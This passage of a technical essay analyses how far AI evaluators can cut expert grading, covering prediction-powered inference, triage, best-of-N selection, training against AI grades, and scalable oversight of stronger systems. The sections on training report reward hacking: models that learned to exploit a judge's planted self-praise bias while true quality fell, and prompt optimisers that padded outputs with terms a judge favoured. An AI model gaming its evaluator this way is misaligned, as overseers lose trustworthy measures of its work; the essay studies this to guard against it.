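The company should choose the double-graded outputs with a random number generator before anyone looks at them. It can partly check an existing sample by comparing A and A′, the evaluator's pass rates on the two sets of outputs. In the running example, the gap between them has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a gap of more than about six points is a warning sign. If the 200 double-graded outputs came from an older version with a pass rate of 60%, the expected gap would be 12 points. The check can miss a selection that leaves the evaluator's pass rate unchanged, such as choosing only outputs that are easy to grade.

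After changing the evaluator or its prompt, the company has to measure the evaluator's errors again. It may not need new expert grades, because the new evaluator can grade the existing double-graded outputs, provided nobody used them to design or select it. If the system under test or its prompt changes, experts need to grade a fresh random sample, especially if developers have trained the new version to score well with the same evaluator.

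Finally, the company should calculate an interval from the ground-truth grades alone and compare its width with that of the PPI interval. In the running example, the 95% interval is about 11.1 points wide with ground-truth grades alone and 9.3 with PPI. If PPI doesn't narrow the interval, the AI grades haven't saved any ground-truth grading. The company should decide in advance which interval to report, because always picking the narrower one makes the result look more certain than it is. A PPI interval less than about 71% as wide as the ground-truth one implies an efficiency factor above 2. If the evaluator is no more accurate than the system, the factor-of-two theorem rules out a real saving that large, and the most likely explanation is that the double-graded sample is too small.

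## Judging single outputs: selection, triage and training rewards

The factor-of-two limit applies only to estimating averages. A company may also use an AI evaluator to decide which outputs experts should read, which of several answers to send to a customer, or which outputs to reward in training. PPI doesn't help with these decisions, because it corrects only the average, but some of the possible savings are much larger than a factor of two.

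### Finding the bad outputs

Suppose the company wants to find and fix its bad outputs rather than count them. In the running example, the evaluator fails 220 of every 1,000 outputs, and 140 of those are bad. Experts who review only those 220 find 70% of the 200 bad outputs, with about 1.6 reviews for each one found. Picking outputs at random would take five. This triage cuts the work per bad output found by a factor of 3.2, although the same evaluator can't raise the efficiency factor for the pass rate above 1.51.

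The table shows what happens with the same sensitivity and specificity as the system improves.

| System's pass rate | Outputs flagged per 1,000 | Bad outputs found | Reviews per bad output found | Reviews if chosen at random | Triage saving (factor) | Limit on τ for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 350 of 500 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 220 | 140 of 200 | 1.6 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.51 |
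| 95% | 130 | 35 of 50 | 3.7 | 20 | 5.4 | 1.18 |
| 99% | 106 | 7 of 10 | 15 | 100 | 6.6 | 1.04 |

As bad outputs become rarer, AI grades save more ground-truth grading when the goal is to find them, and less when the goal is to estimate the average. A random search for rare bad outputs takes very long, so a list of flagged outputs is useful even if most are false alarms. Those false alarms make the AI grades nearly useless for estimating the average.

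An evaluator that meets the frontier condition can also save far more than half of the work in triage. When the pass rate is 99%, the best such evaluator, described earlier, rejects every bad output and about as many good ones. Experts who review only the rejected outputs therefore need about two reviews to find each bad output, instead of 100.

But triage gives no information about the bad outputs that the evaluator passes, because the experts would never see them. In the running example, there are 60 of these per thousand. In the batch of agent conversations described earlier, the AI judge flagged nothing, so reviewing only the flagged cases would have found none of the 23 defects.

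The company can estimate how many bad outputs it is missing by having experts also read a random sample of the outputs that passed. A sample of 100 from the 780 would contain about eight bad outputs, which implies about 60 in total, with a standard error of 19. Finding all 60 would require reading all 780, or 13 reviews per bad output. That is more reviews per bad output than if experts read outputs chosen at random before the evaluator sorted them.

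### Drawing answers until one passes

The company can also use the evaluator to choose which answer to send out, by drawing new answers to a question until one passes. In the running example, this raises the chance that the answer is good from 80% to 92%. Allowing more draws doesn't raise it further, because an accepted answer is equally likely to be good whether it came on the first draw or the fiftieth.

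In general, Bayes' rule gives the share of good answers among those that pass:

bp / ( bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) ).

The rule is easier to use with odds, the number of good answers for each bad one. A pass multiplies the odds by p/(1 − q), which here is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, so 92% of the chosen answers are good. On a harder task where 10% of answers are good, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, or 25%. To reach 92% on that task, the evaluator could pass at most about 0.8% of the bad answers, instead of 30%.

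The best evaluator for choosing answers may be a poor one for estimating averages. Suppose experts pass 80% of answers, and a strict evaluator passes only half of the good answers but just 5% of the bad ones. It agrees with the experts on 59% of answers and has a ρ² of 0.13. Yet choosing only answers it passes multiplies the odds of getting a good one by ten, so almost 98% of the chosen answers are good. The company needs more draws to find them, 2.4 per question on average instead of 1.3.

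All these figures assume that every question is equally hard for the system. Suppose instead that the system always answers 80% of the questions well and always answers the rest badly. Drawing again then doesn't help, because on the hard questions the company keeps drawing until the evaluator passes a bad answer by mistake, and the share of good final answers stays at 80%. Throwing away the answers that the evaluator rejects, without replacing them, would still make 92% of the remaining answers good, but it would leave 22% of the questions unanswered.

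Real systems fall between these extremes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Filtering can also do harm if there is only one attempt. Iyengar's data include an AI verifier that estimates whether patches for the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified are correct. Accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there were no other attempts to use instead.

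### Weak models and unlimited attempts

Even with many attempts, a weak model may not match a strong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They let each model try until its program passed the standard tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. The passing programs of weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, even unlimited attempts would leave the weaker model less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt.

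Stroebl and his co-authors then assigned a penalty to every wrong program that passed. When that penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main test, even though making more attempts carried no penalty of its own. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With the same penalty and the evaluator in the running example, giving up is better on any question where the system gives a good answer less than 57% of the time.

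These models are old, but Iyengar's later analysis of the same data shows that any evaluator's specificity can depend on which model it grades. The standard HumanEval tests pass 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, so their specificity is 98.5% for Vicuna-7B and 69% for GPT-4o.

This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' result because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

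### Choosing the highest score

Many evaluators give a score instead of a pass or fail. Best-of-N selection generates N answers and submits the one with the highest score. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the limits of this method. It is a separate paper from the one with the factor-of-two theorem.

Any cut-off turns the score into pass/fail grades with their own p and q. Plotting p against 1 − q for every cut-off gives the evaluator's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Let k be the slope of this curve at its strict end, where the cut-off is so high that hardly any answer passes. For a single question with pass rate b, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

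kb / ( kb + 1 − b )

as N grows. This is Bayes' rule again, with k in place of p/(1 − q). Drawing until an answer exceeds a cut-off has the same limit as the cut-off gets stricter. If some good answers score higher than every bad one, the limit is 100%.

The limit therefore depends only on the evaluator's very highest scores, while the first few extra answers help most when the evaluator is good at spotting clearly bad ones. From this, Dorner, Chen and colleagues prove that nobody can predict the limit from accuracy at small N alone. Two evaluators can give almost identical accuracy up to any given N, after which one approaches 0% and the other 100% as N grows. Even if the ROC curve's slope only falls as the cut-off loosens, accuracy may stall at its current level or rise to 100%.

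They checked the theory with Qwen and Llama models on school maths problems. On one problem, best-of-N accuracy was nearly the same with every evaluator for up to three answers, then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter evaluator were equally useful when choosing from a few answers and differed only when choosing from more. A company that tests both at small N might conclude that it doesn't need the larger one.

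Ground-truth grades make prediction possible because they show the evaluator's errors as well as the accuracy so far. Iyengar used 32 graded answers per problem to predict success with up to 8,192 attempts. With simulated evaluators, these predictions were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results. With real code tests, the advantage was much smaller (2.1 points versus 2.8).

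Accuracy can also fall as N grows. Suppose one in a hundred bad answers scores higher than any good one. If 80% of answers pass, these high-scoring bad answers make up 0.2% of the total. The chance that at least one appears is 2% among ten answers and 86% among a thousand, and whenever one appears, the company submits a bad answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring good and bad answers. If scores follow normal distributions, accuracy can decline when the scores of bad answers vary widely. In the experiments of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the decline was greater when the evaluator was trained on fewer or noisier labels.

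Better evaluators raise the limit. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports improvements from finer scores, repeated evaluation and splitting the criteria, including on long agent tasks. But repeated evaluation helps less when judges make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared one verdict from an AI judge, chosen at random from a pool of eight, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the majority raised final accuracy by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. On MATH-500 it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

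### Training against an evaluator

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward, and the reward can be an AI grade. Subtracting the evaluator's average bias from every reward changes nothing, because training depends on which outputs score higher than others.

Training changes the outputs, and with them the evaluator's error rates. Dorner, Chen and colleagues study a simple case in which the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. They prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal model produces only outputs that the evaluator passes, in the same relative proportions as the original model. This has the same effect as drawing from the original model until an answer passes. The table applies this result to the running example, assuming equally hard questions. "Halfway" means half the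 outputs come from the original system and half from the fully trained one.

| | Before training | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| Evaluator passes | 78% | 89% | 100% |
| Sensitivity (p) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Specificity (q) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0 |
| ρ² | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0 |

Training has made the system better, but the evaluator now passes everything, so its grades can't help find the remaining bad outputs or estimate how many there are. The saving of about a third that the company measured before training is gone. The old error rates are already misleading halfway through training, when the Rogan–Gladen formula with the original p and q gives a pass rate of 98% instead of the true 86%.

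Real training can also make a system worse, because a model can learn to produce previously rare outputs that the evaluator overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge that scored a small Qwen model's answers against rubrics. They added a bonus whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise, and separately tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

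On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1, lower than before training. A second AI evaluator doesn't necessarily detect such damage. When the model was trained on an instruction-following dataset, the self-praise bonus lowered its score on a test of that skill from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where another model compares answers, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, while the model trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has similar preferences.

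The model began to exploit some biases much sooner than others. On the instruction-following data, it started exploiting a preference for certain words at about step 116, and the self-praise bonus only at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. So a bias that coincides with quality may be the easiest to exploit. The experiment used no human grades, and it doesn't show how strong such biases are in practice because the researchers chose the size of the bonus.

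Similar problems can arise even when a model's weights don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automatic systems that rewrite prompts to score better with an AI judge. One learned to fill its explanations with terms that the judge scored highly, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change its precision at finding defects in contracts. In another case, an error in the ground-truth labels led the system to delete correct tax rules from its prompt. This is one developer's report on small test sets, but both examples show how an optimiser can turn a few wrong grades into a general fault.

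### Buying expert grades during training

Apart from debate-based rewards, which a later section covers, the main remedy is to keep collecting expert grades as the model changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how many expert grades this takes. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. In each case, a copy of the same model served as the cheap grader, and a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

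Training directly on the expert's grades used on the order of 100,000 grades. It raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of these gains the methods that used fewer expert grades achieved.

| Source of the reward | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap grader with rubrics based on expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
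| Cheap grader retrained on expert feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

With the unchanged grader, the expert's scores rose, then began to fall within a few hundred steps. The results in the first row are from the last checkpoint before the decline, and Ye and Benton could identify that checkpoint only by asking the expert. Rewriting the rubrics during training helped little after the first round. Retraining the grader on fresh outputs worked much better, provided it learned from the expert's full written comments. Graders trained only on the expert's scores were much easier to exploit.

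A threefold to tenfold saving with no loss of quality doesn't conflict with the factor-of-two theorem, because the goal was a better model rather than an unbiased estimate, and the retrained grader learned from explanations as well as scores. The savings might be smaller with human experts, since one language model's judgment may be easier for another to imitate.

### Proved savings in learning from cheap labels

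Mathematical guarantees exist for a simpler kind of learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as good and bad medical answers. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) analyses learning from an expert, whose labels count as correct, and a cheap labeller who is sometimes wrong. Its algorithm also trains a second classifier to predict where the two labellers will disagree, so that the expert can concentrate on those inputs.

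The paper proves that when no available classifier fits the data perfectly, the number of expert labels needed to learn this second classifier grows more slowly than the number needed for the main task, so the overhead is small. The company's savings depend on how common the disagreements are and how easy they are to predict. If the cheap labeller were wrong only about drug doses, and a tenth of the questions were about doses, the expert could skip up to nine tenths of the labels once the algorithm had found the pattern. The factor-of-two theorem excludes such savings because it assumes that the estimator uses only the grades.

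If the mistakes follow no pattern, the company may pay to study the cheap labeller and get little in return. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (2022) includes this cost in its bounds. One term counts the expert labels the company could save if it already knew a limit on the cheap labeller's error, and others count the labels needed to evaluate that labeller. The paper also recommends an explicit rule for when to stop using the cheap labels.

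Neither guarantee applies directly to reinforcement learning, where the model's outputs shift towards the evaluator's mistakes. A classifier that accurately predicted the evaluator's mistakes before training may miss the new ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a broader theory of how many imperfect measures of a goal a learner must see to do well on others it hasn't seen. The answer depends on how the seen and unseen measures are assumed to be related.

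## Grading work that is hard to check

AI evaluators could save the most money on work that takes an expert hours to grade. But such work is also hard for an AI to grade, and experts often disagree about it. The savings therefore depend largely on whether there is something, such as a reference solution, a detailed rubric, a test or a formal proof, that makes the work easier to check than to do.

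### Replications and professional deliverables

Replications of research papers are among the most expensive kinds of work to grade. *PaperBench* gives AI agents 20 machine-learning papers and has them write code that reproduces the results. It estimates that an expert would take about 12 hours to grade a replication of one paper, which costs $1,200 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's researchers worked with an author of each paper to split the replications into a total of 8,316 small pass-or-fail requirements. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the paper, one requirement and the most relevant files, and decides whether the submission meets that requirement.

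To test the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The judge's accuracy, precision (the share of its passes that are correct) and recall (its sensitivity) all averaged 0.83. If these averages described a single two-by-two table, passes and fails would be equally common and ρ² would be (2 × 0.83 − 1)², or 0.44. The judge could then reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most 44%, which corresponds to a τ of 1.8.

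It would save less money than that. At $66 per submission, the judge costs 5.5% as much as an expert. With the best fixed share from the section on budgets, the company would send 27% of submissions to experts and spend 18% less than it would on experts alone. This calculation applies the ρ² for single requirements to whole submissions, where some of the judge's errors may cancel out. It also ignores the cost of producing the submissions. *PaperBench* estimates that a 12-hour run of an agent using OpenAI's o1 costs $400. If the company has to pay for every run, using the judge saves nothing, because even the best combination of judge and experts costs slightly more than experts alone.

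A stronger judge doesn't change this. Using o1 raises accuracy only to 0.84 but raises the price to $830 per submission. Even if the runs were free, judging with o1 would save money only if it cost less than about $185.

Patwardhan and colleagues built a GPT-5-based grader for GDPval's professional deliverables. Its agreement with experts is 65.7%, about five points below the experts' 70.8% agreement with each other. These figures give partial credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't, so they don't convert exactly to ρ². But if there were no ties and the model being graded won half its comparisons, the grader's ρ² would be 0.10, and the experts' disagreement with each other would limit any evaluator to 0.42. The grader would then achieve only about a quarter of the possible savings.

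The grader agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own responses. Experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell apart from a professional's. The researchers marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, for example because the grader had no internet access or couldn't run the required programming language. Unless experts grade such tasks, the estimate covers only the tasks the grader can handle.

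### Reference solutions and marking schemes

With an answer key, a model can grade answers to problems it often can't solve. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade its own and o3's answers to Olympiad problems that have a short final answer. The grader saw the correct answer each time. The table compares its grades with those of human experts.

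| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 517 | 8 | 525 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 274 | 275 |

These counts give a ρ² of 0.95 and a τ of about 21, but the sample contains only nine mistakes, so the true τ could be from about 10 to 45. Gemini 2.5 Pro solves only 68% of these problems, so it would have made far more mistakes if it had graded against its own answers. When given the correct answers, it has an error ratio of 0.03, well below the maximum of 0.2 for a tenfold saving.

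This large saving matters little, however, because a person can also compare a short answer with a key quickly. Proofs take much longer to grade, since a single gap in a long argument can invalidate everything after it. For proofs, Luong and colleagues gave the grader a reference solution and grading guidelines. The grader's average scores for whole models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.87 to 0.96. As with BLEU in translation, such correlations don't show how well it grades single proofs, so we can't use them to work out the savings. The researchers still used human grades for their main results on proofs.

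*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) uses this proof grader for most of its results but warns that it can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. As a check, Olympiad medallists, problem writers and mathematicians graded the proofs from one full run with each of two Gemini models, without knowing which system wrote them. Their scores were close to the grader's.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on single proofs. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 United States Olympiad and inserted errors that should lose a chosen number of points, producing 48 flawed proofs. Two experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones.

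The experts' kappa with each other was 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. However, some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without a reference because they often couldn't follow the solution and made things up.

Kappa can make an evaluator look less useful than it is, because it penalises bias, which PPI removes. In one comparison, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average. A positive kappa is never higher than the correlation, so its square is a lower limit for ρ². DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a kappa of 0.66, so its ρ² is at least 0.44 and the upper limit on τ is at least 1.8. With only 48 proofs, these figures are rough, and they may not hold for real proofs, whose grades could be distributed very differently.

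Ospanov and colleagues also improved some graders without retraining them. Their method has the model argue for each possible grade, then judge how fair the arguments are, returning more often to the grades that look most promising. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 with a majority vote over 16 attempts to 0.63 with this method. DeepSeek V4 Flash's kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

Results on student exams are similar. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on grading an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation with human total scores, at 0.58. That gives a ρ² of 0.34 and a τ of 1.5, the same as in the running example.

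When a task has no single right answer, a rubric can replace a reference solution. In HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for each medical conversation, and a model checks an answer against them one by one. Much of the experts' judgment goes into the rubric, which can be incomplete. If the rubric omits a dangerous drug interaction, even an evaluator that applies it perfectly can give full marks to an answer that overlooks the interaction.

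### What the evaluator has to see

An evaluator can't detect that an answer contradicts a document the evaluator hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. An evaluator that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it identified a price range in one of them.

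Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, with and without the source text, on a dataset of statements that should follow from that text. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. By the upper bound from the section on testing evaluators, ρ² can be at most 0.17 without the source and 0.59 with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but the cheapest judge with the source was much more accurate than the most expensive one without it.

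Giving the judges only the most relevant 11% of the source text kept 98% of the recall, which could make each AI grade cheaper. Requiring the judges to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Giving the judge a reference answer as well can make its grading less precise. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the source article. An article can have many good summaries, and a judge may treat any difference from the reference as an error. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. Proofs may fall between these cases, because a correct proof can take a different route from the reference solution.

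Missing information does more damage when a system revises its work on the judge's advice. In a test of following instructions, the judge saw the system's output but not the instructions. Revising on the judge's feedback lowered the share of requirements that the output met from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without giving it feedback raised the share to 87%. These results come from a company's preprint, whose measurements are more useful than its theory because most of the theory's numerical predictions failed.

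A judge can't grade some work from documents alone. If an agent reports that it has updated a database, the judge has to look at the database to tell whether it did. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that can run code, inspect files or search for facts before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, these judges did better than ordinary ones only in some cases. The benchmarks mostly tested preferences between answers, so they may not show how much the tools help when a verdict depends on outside evidence.

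### Tests and formal proofs

Running the work can replace some of the judgment that grading requires. *PaperBench* executes each submission on a fresh machine and gives the judge the log and output files. The judge was best at deciding whether the results matched the paper's, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for deciding whether the code correctly implemented a method. If passes and fails were equally common and the judge made both kinds of mistake equally often, ρ² would be 0.77 for results and 0.19 for code. The company could then use the judge for most of the work on results and have experts concentrate on the code.

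In formal proof checking, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step without having to judge whether the argument is convincing. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written in Lean almost certainly holds. An expert still has to confirm that the Lean version states the intended theorem, but this usually takes far less time than checking a long proof.

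In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians mainly have to check the theorem statements of the formalised results, but for the rest they have to read the arguments themselves or rely on evaluators like those Ospanov and colleagues tested.

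For estimating how many manuscripts in such a collection are correct, formal checking is close to the best evaluator in the factor-of-two theorem, whose only errors are failing good work. At a pass rate of 80%, having experts grade only that evaluator's fails raised τ from 1.6 to 4, but the company had to know that all the passes were good. It can learn this about an ordinary AI evaluator only by collecting more expert grades, whereas with formal proofs it only needs to check the theorem statements.

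### When experts disagree

As with the MT-Bench votes, no evaluator can predict the part of a grade that depends on which expert gives it. If disagreement between experts accounts for 30% of the variance in their grades, ρ² is at most 0.7 and τ is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Disagreement of this size is realistic even for pass/fail grades. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% between graders in mathematics competitions that mark answers only right or wrong. If graders agree on a share A of outputs and each passes a share b, the correlation between their grades is

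1 − (1 − A) / ( 2b(1 − b) ).

With an agreement rate of A = 0.904 and a pass rate of b = 0.8, the correlation between two experts' grades is 0.70. This is also the upper limit on ρ², because the correlation between two experts equals the share of the variance in their grades that doesn't come from disagreement. At a pass rate of 95%, the same agreement rate would give a correlation of −0.01, so the two experts' grades would share almost no information about which outputs are good.

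The limit varies greatly between tasks. On the Olympiad proofs with inserted errors, the two experts' grades had a correlation of 0.89. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers to proof questions, and their grades had a correlation of only 0.49. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level proofs, pairs of graders gave exactly the same score, from 0 to 3, in 56% of comparisons and were within one point in 90%. The correlation can't be calculated from these percentages alone, because it also depends on how the scores are spread.

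Executive decisions are even harder to grade consistently. *EuroExec* has 413 tasks based on real business cases, and two experts graded six models' answers to each task. Grading all six answers took an expert about five hours, or 50 minutes per answer. The correlation between the experts' grades was 0.29 on a general rubric for qualities such as reasoning and communication, and 0.52 on a checklist of five to ten requirements specific to each task. The more specific criteria therefore raised the limit on τ from 1.4 to 2.1 without any change to the evaluator.

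The table compares these limits with the evaluators' results. The values of ρ² and τ are calculated from the published figures. An asterisk marks values that assume no ties and a win rate of 50%.

| Work | Correlation between experts | Limit on τ for a perfect evaluator | Measured evaluator's ρ² | Measured evaluator's limit on τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Olympiad answers with a key (Luong and colleagues) | – | – | 0.95 | 21 |
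| Olympiad proofs with a marking scheme (Ospanov and colleagues) | 0.89 | 9.1 | At least 0.44 | At least 1.8 |
| Requirements for research replications (*PaperBench*) | – | – | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Discrete mathematics exam (Sapkota and Murshed) | – | – | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| Executive decisions, checklist (*EuroExec*) | 0.52 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Undergraduate proofs (*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*) | 0.49 | 2.0 | – | – |
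| Professional deliverables (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 0.42* | 1.7* | 0.10* | 1.1* |
| Executive decisions, general rubric (*EuroExec*) | 0.29 | 1.4 | – | – |

Olympiad proofs leave the most room for better evaluators. For professional deliverables and executive decisions, even a perfect evaluator would save only about 30 to 50% of the grades. The limits for EuroExec may be too high, because its correlations combine answers from strong and weak models. Within a single model's answers, quality probably varies less, so disagreement makes up more of the variance.

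*EuroExec* also tested an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro. On the general rubric, the rank correlation across a task's six answers was 0.48 between the judge and an individual expert, but only 0.35 between two experts. The paper calls this an artefact of the judge exaggerating the differences between models, but exaggeration alone can't raise a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the answers. Another possible explanation is that the judge's grades contain less random variation than a second expert's. An evaluator's correlation with one expert can be as high as the square root of the correlation between experts, so a judge can correlate better with an expert than a second expert does and still save little grading.

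The judge exaggerated the differences between the models' average scores. On the checklist, experts gave the best model 61.9% and the worst 37.8%, while the judge gave them 61.0% and 27.2%. The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, but its bias ranged from about −1 to −11 points. A company that measured the bias on the best model and used it to correct the worst model's score would be almost ten points off.

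Using the average of several experts' grades as the ground truth raises the limit on τ, but it doesn't save more expert time. Suppose disagreement accounts for 30% of the variance in single grades. Averaging three experts' grades reduces that share to 12.5%, so a perfect evaluator could reach a τ of 8 instead of 3.3. But each ground-truth grade takes three times as much expert time, and for a fixed number of expert grades, the final standard error with a perfect evaluator is the same. With an imperfect evaluator, it is better to grade three times as many outputs with one expert each, because that also averages out more of the evaluator's errors.

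This argument assumes that the experts' deviations from the average expert's grade are independent from one output to the next. If one strict expert grades all 200 outputs, the estimate will be too low, and the standard error won't show it. The company should therefore assign outputs at random to several experts and have at least two of them grade some of the same outputs, so it can measure how much they disagree.

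### When the ground truth is wrong

Disagreement makes an estimate less precise, but ground truth that is wrong in a consistent direction biases it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that uses software tests as ground truth. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so about 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed even if every problem outside the audit is sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix may pass a flawed test that rejects other correct solutions.

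Bad tests can make a good evaluator look poor. Suppose a system writes 1,000 solutions, 800 of which work, but the tests reject 100 of the working ones. A perfect evaluator passes all 800, but 100 of those passes count as errors when compared with the tests, so its ρ² is 0.58 and its τ can't exceed 2.4. PPI then treats the ten-point difference between the evaluator and the tests as evaluator bias and lowers the estimate from the true 80% to 70%.

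Reviewing disagreements, as recommended earlier, would reveal the problem, because every disagreement in this example is an error in the tests. But if the company corrects the ground truth only where the evaluator and the tests disagree, it will miss the errors they share and overestimate the evaluator's accuracy. The expert should therefore also review a random sample of cases where the evaluator and the tests agree.

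## Overseeing systems that are stronger than the evaluator

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check by themselves. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But developers cannot have lawyers read an entire contract for every training example.

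A developer could have an older, weaker model grade a stronger one and correct its grades with a smaller number of expert grades. Under the factor-of-two theorem, a developer who would otherwise need 10,000 expert grades still needs at least 5,000 if the weaker model agrees with the experts no more often than the stronger model succeeds. Dorner and colleagues conclude that the number of expert grades needed stays within the same order of magnitude with or without the evaluator. Their setup explicitly includes safety benchmarks, where experts grade each output as safe or unsafe.

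Overseeing a stronger system may take less expert work than this, because the theorem takes the evaluator's errors as given and doesn't cover methods that make the outputs easier to judge. The theorem also assumes that experts can supply ground truth. If no expert can tell whether an output is good, PPI has no ground truth to correct the AI grades with, and the developer first has to find a way to get reliable grades.

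### When failures are rare

Suppose 99% of a system's outputs are safe, and an evaluator passes 99% of the safe outputs and catches 80% of the unsafe ones. The expected results for 10,000 outputs are as follows.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Unsafe outputs | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 9,821 | 179 | 10,000 |

The evaluator agrees with the ground truth 98.8% of the time, but it makes 119 mistakes and the system makes only 100, so the frontier condition holds. ρ² is 0.35 and τ is 1.5. To estimate the unsafe share with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the developer needs 9,900 ground-truth grades without the evaluator and about 6,400 with it, even if AI grades are free.

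As in the earlier examples, the saving shrinks as bad outputs become rarer. If only one output in a thousand is unsafe and the evaluator's error rates stay the same, τ falls to 1.06. Estimating the unsafe share with a standard error of a tenth of its value then takes about 94,000 ground-truth grades instead of 99,900.

Mistakes that the evaluator shares with the system would also reduce the saving. If the evaluator in the table caught only 40% of the unsafe outputs, τ would be 1.1.

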